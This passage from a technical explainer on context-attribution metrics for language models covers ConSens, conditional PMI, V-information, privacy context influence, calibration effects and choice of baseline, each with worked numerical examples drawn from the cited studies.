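*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of the earlier persuasion score and proposes a directional one, the "targeted persuasion score". The user names a target answer, and the score measures how much closer the context brings the model's distribution to it. The simplest version is the rise in the target's probability. In the two-way example, the score is +0.4 if the target is A and −0.4 if it is B. Other versions account for how close an answer is to the target, so that on a ten-point scale a rating of 7 counts as closer to 9 than a rating of 3 does.

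One of their experiments shows why direction matters. They had Qwen 2.5 7B place sentences from British party manifestos on a left–right scale, with experts' ratings as the target. Adding detailed definitions of left and right moved the model slightly towards the experts, by 0.011 on average for social issues and 0.016 for economic ones. Adding five rated examples instead moved it further, but towards the experts on social issues (by 0.062) and away from them on economic ones (by 0.072).

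If the target is the correct answer, this is again a reference-based score, but it uses probabilities instead of log probabilities. It also needs a limited set of possible answers, so it suits ratings and multiple-choice questions better than free text.

### The likelihood difference

The third form compares the output written with the context to the output written without it, each scored under its own condition. Pombal, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *A Context-aware Framework for Translation-mediated Conversations*, use it alongside P-CXMI to study translations of customer-service chats:

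$$\mathrm{LD} = \log p(\hat{y}_c \mid x, c) - \log p(\hat{y}_0 \mid x)$$

They describe it as showing how context affects the likelihood of the generated translation. But there are two generated translations, so the likelihood difference isn't a PMI. Adding and subtracting $\log p(\hat{y}_c \mid x)$ shows how the two are related:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \underbrace{\log \frac{p(\hat{y}_c \mid x, c)}{p(\hat{y}_c \mid x)}}_{\text{conditional PMI of } \hat{y}_c} + \underbrace{\log \frac{p(\hat{y}_c \mid x)}{p(\hat{y}_0 \mid x)}}_{\text{difference between the texts}}$$

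The second term compares how probable the two texts are without the context. It is zero when the texts are identical. When $\hat{y}_0$ is the most probable output without the context, the term is zero or negative, so the likelihood difference can't exceed the conditional PMI.

Suppose a translation model gives *es* a probability of 0.8 and *sie* 0.1 without context, and gives *sie* 0.8 with context. The context has reversed the model's choice, and the conditional PMI of *sie* is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. The likelihood difference is ln(0.8/0.8), or zero, because it measures whether the model is more confident in its new answer than it was in its old one. A zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the context.

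The two outputs may also differ in length, so *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) compares their average log-likelihoods per token. It uses questions that models answered correctly both with and without relevant documents. Across three models and four sets of questions, the answers written with documents had significantly higher averages in seven of the twelve comparisons and lower averages in four of the other five. The researchers conclude that relevant documents raise the model's confidence, but in these results the effect depends a lot on the questions.

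### How ConSens is calculated

ConSens (Vankov and colleagues) uses a small model to compute the likelihood of an existing answer twice, once with the context and once with the context left blank. It combines the two likelihoods into one score between −1 and 1.

1. Remove punctuation, function words such as "a" and "and", and every word that already appears in the question.
2. For each remaining word, take the inverse of its probability. Vankov and colleagues call this the word's perplexity. A word with a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100.
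3. Average the perplexities, once with the context empty ($P_E$) and once with the context present ($P_C$).
4. Take the logarithm of the ratio, $r = \ln(P_E / P_C)$.
5. Rescale it as $2/(1 + e^{-r}) - 1$.

The last two steps simplify. Since $e^{-r} = P_C/P_E$,

$$\text{ConSens} = \frac{2}{1 + P_C/P_E} - 1 = \frac{2P_E}{P_E + P_C} - 1 = \frac{P_E - P_C}{P_E + P_C}$$

The score is the difference between the two perplexities divided by their sum, so the logarithm and the exponential cancel out. The score is 0.82 if the context cuts perplexity to a tenth and 0.98 if it cuts perplexity to a hundredth, so large effects are squeezed together near 1. Vankov and colleagues warn against treating the scale as linear, as in claiming that one document had twice the effect of another.

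The averaging in step 3 affects the result more. These are the word perplexities for the David Baker answer with no context and with the sentence on protein design.

| | "biochemist" | "computational" | "biologist" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 4,814.38 | 7,117.10 | 1.61 | 3,977.70 |
| Protein sentence | 263.73 | 293.92 | 1.72 | 186.46 |

The formula gives (3,977.70 − 186.46) / (3,977.70 + 186.46), or 0.91, the value that Vankov and colleagues report. "Biologist" makes up about one part in 7,000 of the first mean, so it has practically no effect on the score. The usual perplexity calculation averages the logarithms and then takes the exponential, which weights every word equally. That method gives a score of 0.76.

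| Context | ConSens as printed | Recomputed from the word perplexities | With averaged logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Meaningless sentence | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| English footballer | −0.94 | −0.92 | −0.77 |

The second and third printed values don't quite match the perplexities printed beside them, though the differences don't change the interpretation.

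The choice of average can change the sign of the score as well as its size. Suppose an answer has five content words. The context raises four of them from a probability of 0.1 to 0.9, and lowers the fifth, a rare surname, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. ConSens is −0.33, because the surname accounts for nearly all of the mean both with and without the context. Averaging logarithms instead gives a score of +0.67. *SCORE* averages logarithms, so one unlikely word has much less influence there.

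### What the ConSens experiments tested

Vankov and colleagues ran three experiments, using Llama 3.2 1B as the scoring model.

The first used WikiEval, a public set of questions with excerpts from Wikipedia. Each question has two answers from ChatGPT, one written with the excerpt and one without. The mean score was 0.83 for the answers written with the excerpt and −0.34 for the others. The AUC, the probability that a random answer written with the excerpt scores higher than a random one written without it, was 0.92. The KL result above predicts a difference in this direction if the model that wrote the answers also scores them. Here Llama scored ChatGPT's answers, so the difference wasn't guaranteed, but it isn't very surprising.

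The second experiment was harder because both contexts were on the same topic. GPT-4o wrote a question about two consecutive sentences of a biomedical abstract and answered it using the whole abstract. For each of 657 questions, Vankov and colleagues then scored the same answer against the full abstract and against the abstract without those two sentences. The mean score was 0.95 with the full abstract and 0.27 without the two sentences, and AUC was 0.93. Some scores came close to 1 even without the two sentences. Text on the right topic was often enough to make the answer more probable, so a positive score doesn't establish that the context contains the relevant evidence.

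In the third experiment, a search system retrieved three abstracts for each question and GPT-4o answered from all three. The researchers kept the 88% of cases in which the search had found the abstract the question was based on. They then removed the abstracts one at a time and recalculated the score. Removing that abstract gave the lowest score 89% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The AUC was 0.88.

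The ConSens paper compares its method with two others. The first, a commercial tool called Tonic Validate, has GPT-4 Turbo list the main points of an answer and check each against the context. The second converts the answer and the context into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measures how similar the embeddings are. The paper also repeats the ConSens scoring with larger Llama models.

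| AUC | With or without the excerpt | Full or partial abstract | Three abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConSens, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| ConSens, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| ConSens, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ConSens, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Tonic Validate | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

ConSens tied with Tonic Validate in the first experiment, clearly beat it in the second and did slightly worse in the third. It is much cheaper to run because a one-billion-parameter model can do the scoring. Vankov and colleagues conclude that the size of the scoring model makes little difference. The first two experiments are consistent with this, but in the third, AUC falls with each increase in model size, from 0.88 to 0.82.

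All three experiments test whether ConSens can identify the context an answer came from. That is good evidence that it tracks reliance on context. Vankov and colleagues didn't label the answers as right or wrong, so the results don't show how ConSens scores an error that the model took from its context.

### What an output reveals about its context

Privacy researchers use the same comparison to ask how much someone who sees an output can learn about the model's context. For example, an assistant may have a customer's address or medical history in its context while it writes to someone else.

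*Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* (Flemings, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that searching the output for private text can attribute a leak to the context when the model had already learned the text in training. In the paper's example, the context contains John Doe's address, and the model gives it when a user asks. If the model still gives the address after it is deleted from the context, the leak came from the training data.

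They define "context influence" as the change in each output token's log-probability when a stretch of text *s* is removed from the context, ignoring the sign and summing over the output:

$$\tau(s) = \sum_t \Big| \log p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, c \setminus s, y_{<t}) \Big|$$

If *s* is the whole context, each term is the absolute value of one token's conditional PMI. The sign doesn't matter for privacy, since a word that the context made less likely is also a clue to the context's contents.

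The definition of context influence comes from differential privacy, a standard guarantee for systems that handle personal data. A system has this guarantee at level ε if removing any one item from the data changes the probability of every possible result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Context influence measures the actual change for one context and one output token, so it is a lower bound on the system's ε for that token. It can't show that a system is safe, because another context or output might reveal more.

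Adding absolute values instead of signed values also makes the total larger. For the meaningless sentence in the David Baker example, the context changed the three words' log-probabilities by 0.4, −0.7 and −0.2 nats. The conditional PMI is −0.5, but the context influence is 1.4. For an observer who sees the whole answer, positive and negative evidence can cancel, so this answer provides closer to 0.5 nats of evidence.

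Flemings and colleagues tested whether the measure separates context from prior knowledge. They had two 1.3-billion-parameter models, GPT-Neo and OPT, answer 1,000 medical questions with an abstract from the medical database PubMed as context. GPT-Neo's training data included PubMed abstracts, while OPT's didn't.

| | OPT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Context influence (nats per response) | 45.66 | 38.79 |
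| Responses with at least half their tokens copied from the context | 47 | 54 |

GPT-Neo copied slightly more, but the context influenced it less, as we would expect if it had already learned some of the abstracts' content in training. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the models may differ in other ways. For summaries of news articles, the paper gives two different figures for context influence on GPT-Neo, 85.23 and 77.87, and one for OPT, 85.23. If the lower figure is right, OPT's context influence was 9% higher on news as well, compared with 18% higher on the medical questions, so training on PubMed may explain only part of the difference on the medical questions.

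The study also varied how strongly text generation favours the context, a technique for reducing made-up content. When Llama 3 8B summarised news, favouring the context more than usual raised context influence from 64.6 to 99.0 and mostly copied responses from 285 to 429 in 1,000. Favouring it less cut context influence to 16.0 and mostly copied responses to 8 in 1,000, but the summaries were much less similar to the human-written ones. Instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, raised the same model's context influence on the medical questions from 37.0 to 66.4. So the changes that make a model more faithful to its documents also make it reveal more about them.

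A low score doesn't prove privacy. Flemings and colleagues note that the score may be low because the model saw the private text in training, and that more confident models tend to score lower.

An output can also reveal its context without repeating any of it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. The models refused direct requests for the number, but it subtly affected their replies to ordinary, unrelated requests. A program trained on those replies could often work out short numbers, even though the replies did not contain them.

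KL divergence is the average evidence, in nats, that one output gives an observer who knows both distributions and wants to tell whether the context was present. In the two-way example, this is 0.37 nats. Ten independent outputs give 3.7 nats on average, and that much evidence would move an observer from even odds to about 40 to 1.

Other researchers try to limit the leak while the model is writing. *DP-Fusion* (2025) proposes one such method and describes an earlier one, DP-decoding. DP-decoding mixes the model's predicted distribution with a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. Giving the uniform distribution more weight makes the output reveal less about the context, but it also makes the text worse.

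## Choosing the scoring model and knowing what the score assumes

Conditional PMI and related scores use probabilities from a language model, and those probabilities can be wrong. If the model predicts badly whenever the context is missing, the improvement in its predictions when the context is restored will raise the score as if it came from information in the context.

### The gap between the score and the true information

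Write *p* for the true probabilities and *q* for the model's. For a reference-based score, *p* describes the texts that people really write for a given input and context. The score of one example splits into three parts:

$$\log \frac{q(y \mid x, c)}{q(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid x)} + \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{q(y \mid x, c)}$$

The terms in *p* cancel, so this is an identity. Averaging over real examples turns the first part into the true conditional mutual information and the other two into KL divergences:

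$$\mathrm{CXMI} = I(C; Y \mid X) + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, q(\cdot \mid x)\big)}_{\text{error without context}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, c) \,\Vert\, q(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)}_{\text{error with context}}$$

*L2M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for the two halves of a passage, with no separate input.

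Suppose a question has two possible answers, each correct half the time, and the document doesn't help to decide between them. The model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 with the document, but 0.1 and 0.9 without it. The first answer therefore scores ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and the second scores −0.59. The true information is zero, but the average score is 0.51 nats, all of it due to the model's error when the document is missing.

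A model's error with context lowers the score. Mohammed and Niculae trained a translation model on single sentences, and it had a CXMI of −2.10 when they gave it longer inputs. Neither the true information nor the error without context can be negative, so the model's error with context must have been at least 2.10.

A score of zero is ambiguous too. Gohil, Cliff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross Mutual Information* that if the model treats two variables as independent, the average score is zero for any test data, however strongly the variables are actually related.

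Chen and colleagues encountered an error of the first kind when they measured how much the first half of a passage reveals about the second. Most language models expect a special token at the beginning of a text. When the second half is scored alone, this token marks it as the opening of a document, although it may start in the middle of a sentence. Most of the resulting bias was in the first two tokens of the second half, so they corrected the scores of those tokens using counts of short word sequences.

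When a model scores outputs it sampled itself, the error with context is zero but the error without context remains. The average score can therefore exceed the mutual information, as with the persuasion scores of Du and colleagues.

### Information that a model can use

One response is to stop trying to estimate the true information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's theory, the coded message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computation could decode it, but a reader who can't decode it learns practically nothing.

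They define information relative to a class of models, $\mathcal{V}$. With the input held fixed in both terms, as in the conditional version that *Data Checklist* (2024) describes, the definition is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(C \to Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x, c](y)\big]$$

Each "inf" is the lowest average loss that any model in the class can reach, so V-information compares the best model without the context to the best model with it. If the class contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. For smaller classes, decoding a message or rewriting a document more clearly can increase V-information.

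Xu and colleagues require that a model in the class can always predict as it would have without the extra input, a condition they call optional ignorance. This guarantees that V-information is never negative and is zero when the context is unrelated to the text. Neither guarantee holds for a single pretrained model, because a confusing document can make its predictions worse.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced pointwise V-information (PVI), a version of V-information for single examples. They fine-tune one copy of a model to predict labels from inputs and a second copy to predict them from an empty string. The PVI of a new example is the log-probability that the first copy gives the correct label minus the log-probability that the second copy gives it. The average PVI over examples estimates V-information,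 though the PVI of a single example can be negative.

In the example with two answers, the second copy would learn from the training data that each answer is correct half the time, so it would predict 0.5/0.5 and the false gain of 0.51 nats would disappear. The objection that the model's probabilities aren't the true ones also doesn't apply to V-information, because it measures only what this class of models can extract.

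That answer depends on further assumptions:

- Training must find the best model in the class. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, note that nothing guarantees this for large language models.
- The training and test examples must come from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them.
- The models must not overfit. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models for ten rounds on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, V-information ended at its lowest point, although accuracy had fallen only slightly. The models had become less sure of the right labels before they began to choose wrong ones.

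Fine-tuning also changes what the score measures. PVI measures what a model of this kind could learn to extract from the context, but someone checking a deployed chatbot wants to know what that chatbot did. Ordinary conditional PMI uses the deployed model as it is, so the score still includes the error terms.

*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term V-usable information without training a model to measure it. It converts the activity at each layer of an existing model into word probabilities and tracks the probability of the answer given in the context. The no-context term is the same for every layer, so it cancels when layers are compared. In the Llama models tested, the middle layers generally held more usable information about the answer than the last layer. A score computed from the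 final probabilities can therefore miss information that the model extracted in earlier layers and then partly lost.

### The writer's own probabilities or another model's

The probabilities used to test whether a model relied on its context should come from that model, because a separate scorer may depend on the context much more or much less. For example, if a large model answers that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou and a small model scores the answer, the small model may need the context to predict an answer that the large model could produce without it.

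| | Without the document | With the document | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model that wrote the answer | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Small scoring model | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.89 |

The document helped the small model but made little difference to the large one. The opposite can happen when using the evidence takes several steps of reasoning that only the large model can do.

The small model's score is still useful because it shows whether the document makes the answer more predictable to a model that couldn't already predict it well. This is closer to measuring whether the document supports the answer than whether the model that wrote the answer relied on the document. It may partly explain why ConSens works with a one-billion-parameter scorer.

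A middle option is to train the scorer to predict the writer's outputs. Frey and Ethayarajh used this approach to test whether listings on the shopping site Etsy had become more informative to AI shopping agents. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select each product, and they fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B to predict its decisions with and without the listing. After ChatGPT's release, the usable information in the listings about these decisions rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest rise possible. This result describes what the fine-tuned Llama models can predict about GPT-5-mini's choices. It is closer to GPT-5-mini's own dependence on the listings than a scorer without this fine-tuning would get.

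Even with the right model, hidden reasoning can distort the score. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning copies a fact from the document, and the measurer removes the document but keeps the reasoning, the answer will be almost as probable as before and the score will be near zero. The measurer needs to score the reasoning as part of the output or have the model reason again without the document.

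### Prompts that make sense in both conditions

An instruction such as "Answer from the passage below" makes no sense when there is no passage, and the model may then reply that the passage is missing. If, without the passage, the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.97 to 0.02 for this reason, the score rises from 0.02 nats to 3.90. Nearly all of the increase comes from the broken prompt, since the passage is no more informative than before.

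It's safer to use wording that works with or without the context, such as "Answer the question", and to keep everything else identical. Small differences in wording affect some models more than others. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the base model to how a question was phrased. Reading a few outputs from the no-context condition before trusting a score can show whether the model is still attempting the task.

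### Comparing scores between models

One model can score higher than another without using context better. If a document raises the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.90 in model A, the score is 4.50 nats. If the same document raises it from 0.30 to 0.99 in model B, the score is 1.19 nats, even though model B gives the right answer a higher probability both with and without the document.

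The score per token also depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A gain of 4.09 nats for "San Diego" is 2.05 per token if the tokeniser splits it into two tokens, but 1.02 if it splits it into four. Using the total gain, or dividing it by the number of words or characters, avoids this problem.

Comparing how models rank the same examples is safer, but even rankings can depend a good deal on the choice of scorer. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that different models' PVI values correlated above 0.80 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on a test of whether sentences are grammatical.

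### How instruction tuning distorts probabilities

A model is well calibrated if the answers it assigns a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, tend to be better calibrated than versions tuned to follow instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the two versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.06 in the base models to 0.19 in the tuned ones, and to 0.22 with the chat format as well. Accuracy improved at the same time.

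Overconfidence doesn't simply multiply every score by the same factor. Suppose tuning doubles the log-odds between two answers.

| Effect of the context | Calibrated model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses the preference | 0.30 → 0.70, score 0.85 | 0.16 → 0.84, score 1.69 |
| Strengthens an existing preference | 0.70 → 0.90, score 0.25 | 0.84 → 0.99, score 0.16 |

The first score doubles and the second falls by more than a third, so tuning can change which of two contexts scores higher.

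Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a more extreme effect. They asked models to choose among a few options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured how far the models' choices were from those probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance rose with instruction tuning from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In OLMo 2, whose developers released the model from each stage of training, the distance grew at every stage after the base model. Further training on code, without instructions, didn't have this effect on Qwen.

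In some of these tests, GPT-4o's two most probable options were more than 14 nats apart, which makes the second over a million times less probable than the first. A context that reversed their order could produce a very large score, while one that greatly narrowed the gap might never change the output.

A base model is usually the better scorer for estimating how much a document reveals about the correct answer. A tuned model's own probabilities are the right ones for finding out whether that model relied on a document, even if they are badly calibrated, because they determine what it writes.

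### When the probabilities aren't available

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token in any text. Commercial interfaces offer much less. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide for developers, describes a setting that returns the log-probabilities of the tokens the model chose, plus those of up to 20 alternatives at each position. This gives the probability of the model's own output with the context. Conditional PMI also needs the probability of that same output without the context, but if the context is removed, the model will probably write something else, and the setting will return the log-probabilities of that new text instead.

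A one-word label is easier because the measurer can look for it among the listed alternatives in both conditions. If it isn't listed, its probability is at most that of the least likely listed alternative, which gives only a lower limit on the score.

Some newer models don't return even these figures. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported getting no log-probabilities from either model, though the same request worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On OpenAI's forum, users report in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that GPT-5.4 returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, while GPT-5.4-mini had a problem. Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that log-probabilities also come back empty when the request specifies a fixed data format for the output. These are individual users' reports, and support has changed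 between releases, so it's worth testing the exact model and settings before designing a study around them.

**Sampling.** The most direct substitute is to ask the question many times with and without the context and count how often each answer appears. This works for short answers that aren't too rare. In the example of the learned society's meeting, "San Diego" had a probability of 0.48 with the notice and 0.008 without it. In 100 samples without the notice, there is a 45% chance that the answer never appears, which leaves the score undefined. In 1,000 samples it would appear about eight times, but the count could easily vary by chance from five to eleven. The score would then fall between 3.8 and 4.6 nats, while the true value is 4.1.

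A model will hardly ever write a whole paragraph twice in the same words, so counting requires grouping answers by meaning, and the score is then for the meaning. Overconfident models are also a problem for counting. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. If a model gives the same answer nearly every time, counting will miss any context that shifts its probabilities without changing that answer.

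**Contrastive prompts.** Models can often describe a distribution that they can't sample from. In another of Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's answers were 0.52 from the requested distribution when it sampled and 0.03 when it wrote the probabilities down. *PromptNCE* relies on this ability and asks a model to state the probabilities:

1. Show the model the input and a short list of candidate answers, including the one of interest, with an extra option called OTHER.
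2. Ask it to divide a probability of 1 among them.
3. In a separate prompt, ask how common the answer is over all inputs. This prompt includes a few examples from the dataset but no frequencies.
4. Subtract the logarithm of the second probability from that of the first.

The OTHER option matters because a list without it inflates the estimates. If an answer has a probability of 0.1 and the listed answers together have 0.4, a model that must divide all the probability among them will give that answer 0.25.

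*PromptNCE* tests the method on three datasets where the true PMI comes from people's responses. In the first, people give the first word that a cue brings to mind. In the second, they label the emotions in online comments, and in the third, they judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows rank correlations between estimates made with Claude Sonnet 4 and the true PMI for 500 pairs from each dataset.

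| Method | Word association | Emotions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the two probabilities directly | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| PromptNCE | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| PromptNCE with the true base rates | 0.88 | 0.65 | about 0.78 |
| True base rates alone, ignoring the input | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.03 |

PromptNCE's main weakness is the base rate, which is again the no-context term. The last row shows the result of ranking answers only by how common they are, without using the input. This ranking beats PromptNCE on the first two sets, and on emotions it does so even when PromptNCE is given the true base rates. Only the sentence pairs therefore give good evidence that the method detects a relation between two texts.

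Asking the direct question repeatedly and averaging the answers doesn't help much. Ten runs with GPT-5.2 agreed well with one another (0.86) but poorly with people's responses (0.43), and averaging the runs raised agreement with people only to 0.44.

**A trained scoring network.** The classifier that *PMIScore* trains on real and mismatched pairs is a small network. A language model turns each pair into a list of numbers, from which the network produces a score *s*. Training maximises

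$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[s(c, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{s(c, y)}\big]$$

Each pair $(c, y)$ contributes $p(c, y)\,s - p(c)\,p(y)\,e^{s}$ to this total. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $e^{s} = p(c, y) / \big(p(c)\,p(y)\big)$, so the best score is exactly the PMI.

To check this, *PMIScore* builds artificial conversations from 20 contexts and 20 replies with chosen probabilities, and has a language model paraphrase them. The ranges below cover six language models, and "typical error" means root mean squared error.

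| How contexts and replies are related | Correlation with true PMI | Typical error in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly one reply per context | 0.53 to 0.66 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| Related within topics | 0.47 to 0.81 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Unrelated | 0.02 to 0.11 | about 0.5 |

The low correlations in the last row don't matter much, since the true PMI of unrelated texts is zero and there is nothing to rank. The error of half a nat matters more, because it means a small positive score isn't evidence that a reply is related to its context. Larger models generally did better. With related topics, the correlation rose from 0.47 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.81 for the largest.

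The network estimates plain PMI, but two such scores give the conditional version:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(y; c \mid x) = \mathrm{PMI}(y; (x, c)) - \mathrm{PMI}(y; x)$$

The errors of both estimates then affect the result.

Of the three substitutes, only sampling measures how much the model that wrote the text relied on its context. PromptNCE prompts a model to estimate how people respond, and PMIScore learns which replies go with which conversations in a collection. Either can show that an answer and a document are closely related, even if the model that wrote the answer never used the document.

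## Choosing what to compare the context with

Researchers usually compute the no-context term of conditional PMI by leaving the context empty. But removing a passage also shortens the prompt, moves the question earlier and takes away an example of the passage's format and style. These changes can affect the model's predictions whatever the passage says.

### Splitting the effect into presence and content

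Suppose a measurer scores the same answer under three conditions.

| What stands in the prompt | Log-likelihood of the answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −12.0 |
| An irrelevant passage | −9.5 |
| The real passage | −4.0 |

The conditional PMI is 8.0 nats. But 2.5 of these come from having a passage at all, and only 5.5 come from what the real passage says. With *d* for the irrelevant passage, the split is

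$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid x)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{p(y \mid x, d)}{p(y \mid x)}}_{\text{presence}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid x, d)}}_{\text{content}}$$

The terms in *d* cancel, so the two parts always add up to the conditional PMI. The size of each part depends on the choice of *d*, and either can be negative. If the irrelevant passage had lowered the log-likelihood to −13.0, the presence part would be −1.0 and the content part would be 9.0, which is more than the total.

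Using several irrelevant passages makes the split less arbitrary. Suppose three of them give log-likelihoods of −8.5, −9.5 and −10.5. Averaging these gives −9.5 and a content score of 5.5. Averaging the probabilities and then taking the logarithm gives −9.2 and a content score of 5.2. The second method never gives a higher content score than the first, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Either method is reasonable, but a study should state which one it used.

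### Why irrelevant text changes predictions

Words become more probable once they have appeared in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They put a related fact, an unrelated fact or a single random word before questions such as which continent Greece is on. Words from the added text typically had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001 without it. Adding the text could make them 10 to 100 times as probable, a gain of 2.3 to 4.6 nats in log probability. An answer that shares a word with an irrelevant passage can therefore gain several nats.

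Correct answers that weren't in the added text usually became slightly less likely after an unrelated fact or a random word, but a related fact could make them more likely. Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia's main language came first, "Spanish" was among its top answers. That sentence contained no information about Argentina, but it showed what kind of answer to give.

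Liu and Chu found that this kind of help grows with model size. They gave models an opinion on one subject, asked about another, and scored a suitable answer. The unrelated opinion raised the answer's log-probability by 0.06 per token in the smallest Qwen3 model and by 0.27 in the largest, which adds up to 5.4 over a 20-token answer. Adding an opinion even raised the log-probability of the opposite opinion on the same subject, by roughly 0.8 to 1.0 per token in the largest models.

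Researchers disagree about the effect of length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models' performance on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9% to 85% as their inputs grew, although they could still retrieve all the relevant information. Performance also fell when the added text was only whitespace, and when a mask stopped the models from attending to the added text.

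Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that a long context does little harm by itself when the task is to look something up. Each prompt contained a sentence giving a secret four-digit code, surrounded by up to 32,000 tokens of other text. The table shows how much the log-probability that Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the correct code fell at the full length.

| Text around the code | Median fall in nats |
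|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.004 |
| Random numbers, masked | 1.20 |
| Sentences giving other codes in the same format | 4.76 |

Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, and the model wasn't trained on such gaps, so Liu argues that masking isn't a fair test of length. The sentences in the same format were harmful mainly when they gave a different code for the same item. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the mean loss across five small models was at most 0.34 nats without a conflicting code and at least 1.38 nats with one.

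The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Liu also found that whitespace hurt performance on a task that needs more than lookup. On multiple-choice exam questions, 4,096 tokens of whitespace cut the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text cut it only to 57.5%. Padding an empty context with spaces is therefore a poor way to match length. An "irrelevant" passage that contains a rival answer lowers the baseline and so inflates the content score.

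### Four things to compare with

| Comparison condition | What can still differ from the real context | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Length, format, style, topic and facts | Credits the content with the effect of having any text |
| Random tokens of the same length | Format, style, topic and facts | May disrupt the model's predictions altogether |
| Irrelevant passage of the same length and format | Topic and facts | May contain a rival answer, and results vary from passage to passage |
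| Same-topic passage without the key fact | Mainly the key fact | May still hint at the answer, and takes work to prepare |

A same-topic passage splits the content part further. If the answer in the first example has a log-likelihood of −7.0 after such a passage, then the 8.0 nats consist of 2.5 for having a passage, 2.5 for the topic and 3.0 for the key fact. This comparison is the strictest of the four and can be too strict. If the same-topic passage implies the answer in other words, the score for the key fact will be close to zero even though the model relied on the document.

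### What random tokens measure

Random tokens are easy to produce and can contain the answer only by accident. Mohammed and Niculae used them to test three small translation models. They compared the correct context (the five preceding sentences and their translations) with about the same number of tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary.

The concatenation model reads the context and the current sentence as one text. The multi-encoder model reads each with a separate network, called an encoder. The third model learned from single sentences only. The results are for English-to-German translation.

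| Model | CXMI, correct context | CXMI, random context | BLEU: none / correct / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | +0.014 | −0.320 | 23.4 / 23.3 / 20.2 |
| Multi-encoder | −0.002 | −0.002 | 23.7 / 23.7 / 23.7 |
| Sentence-level | −2.10 | −2.98 | 23.2 / 3.5 / 2.5 |

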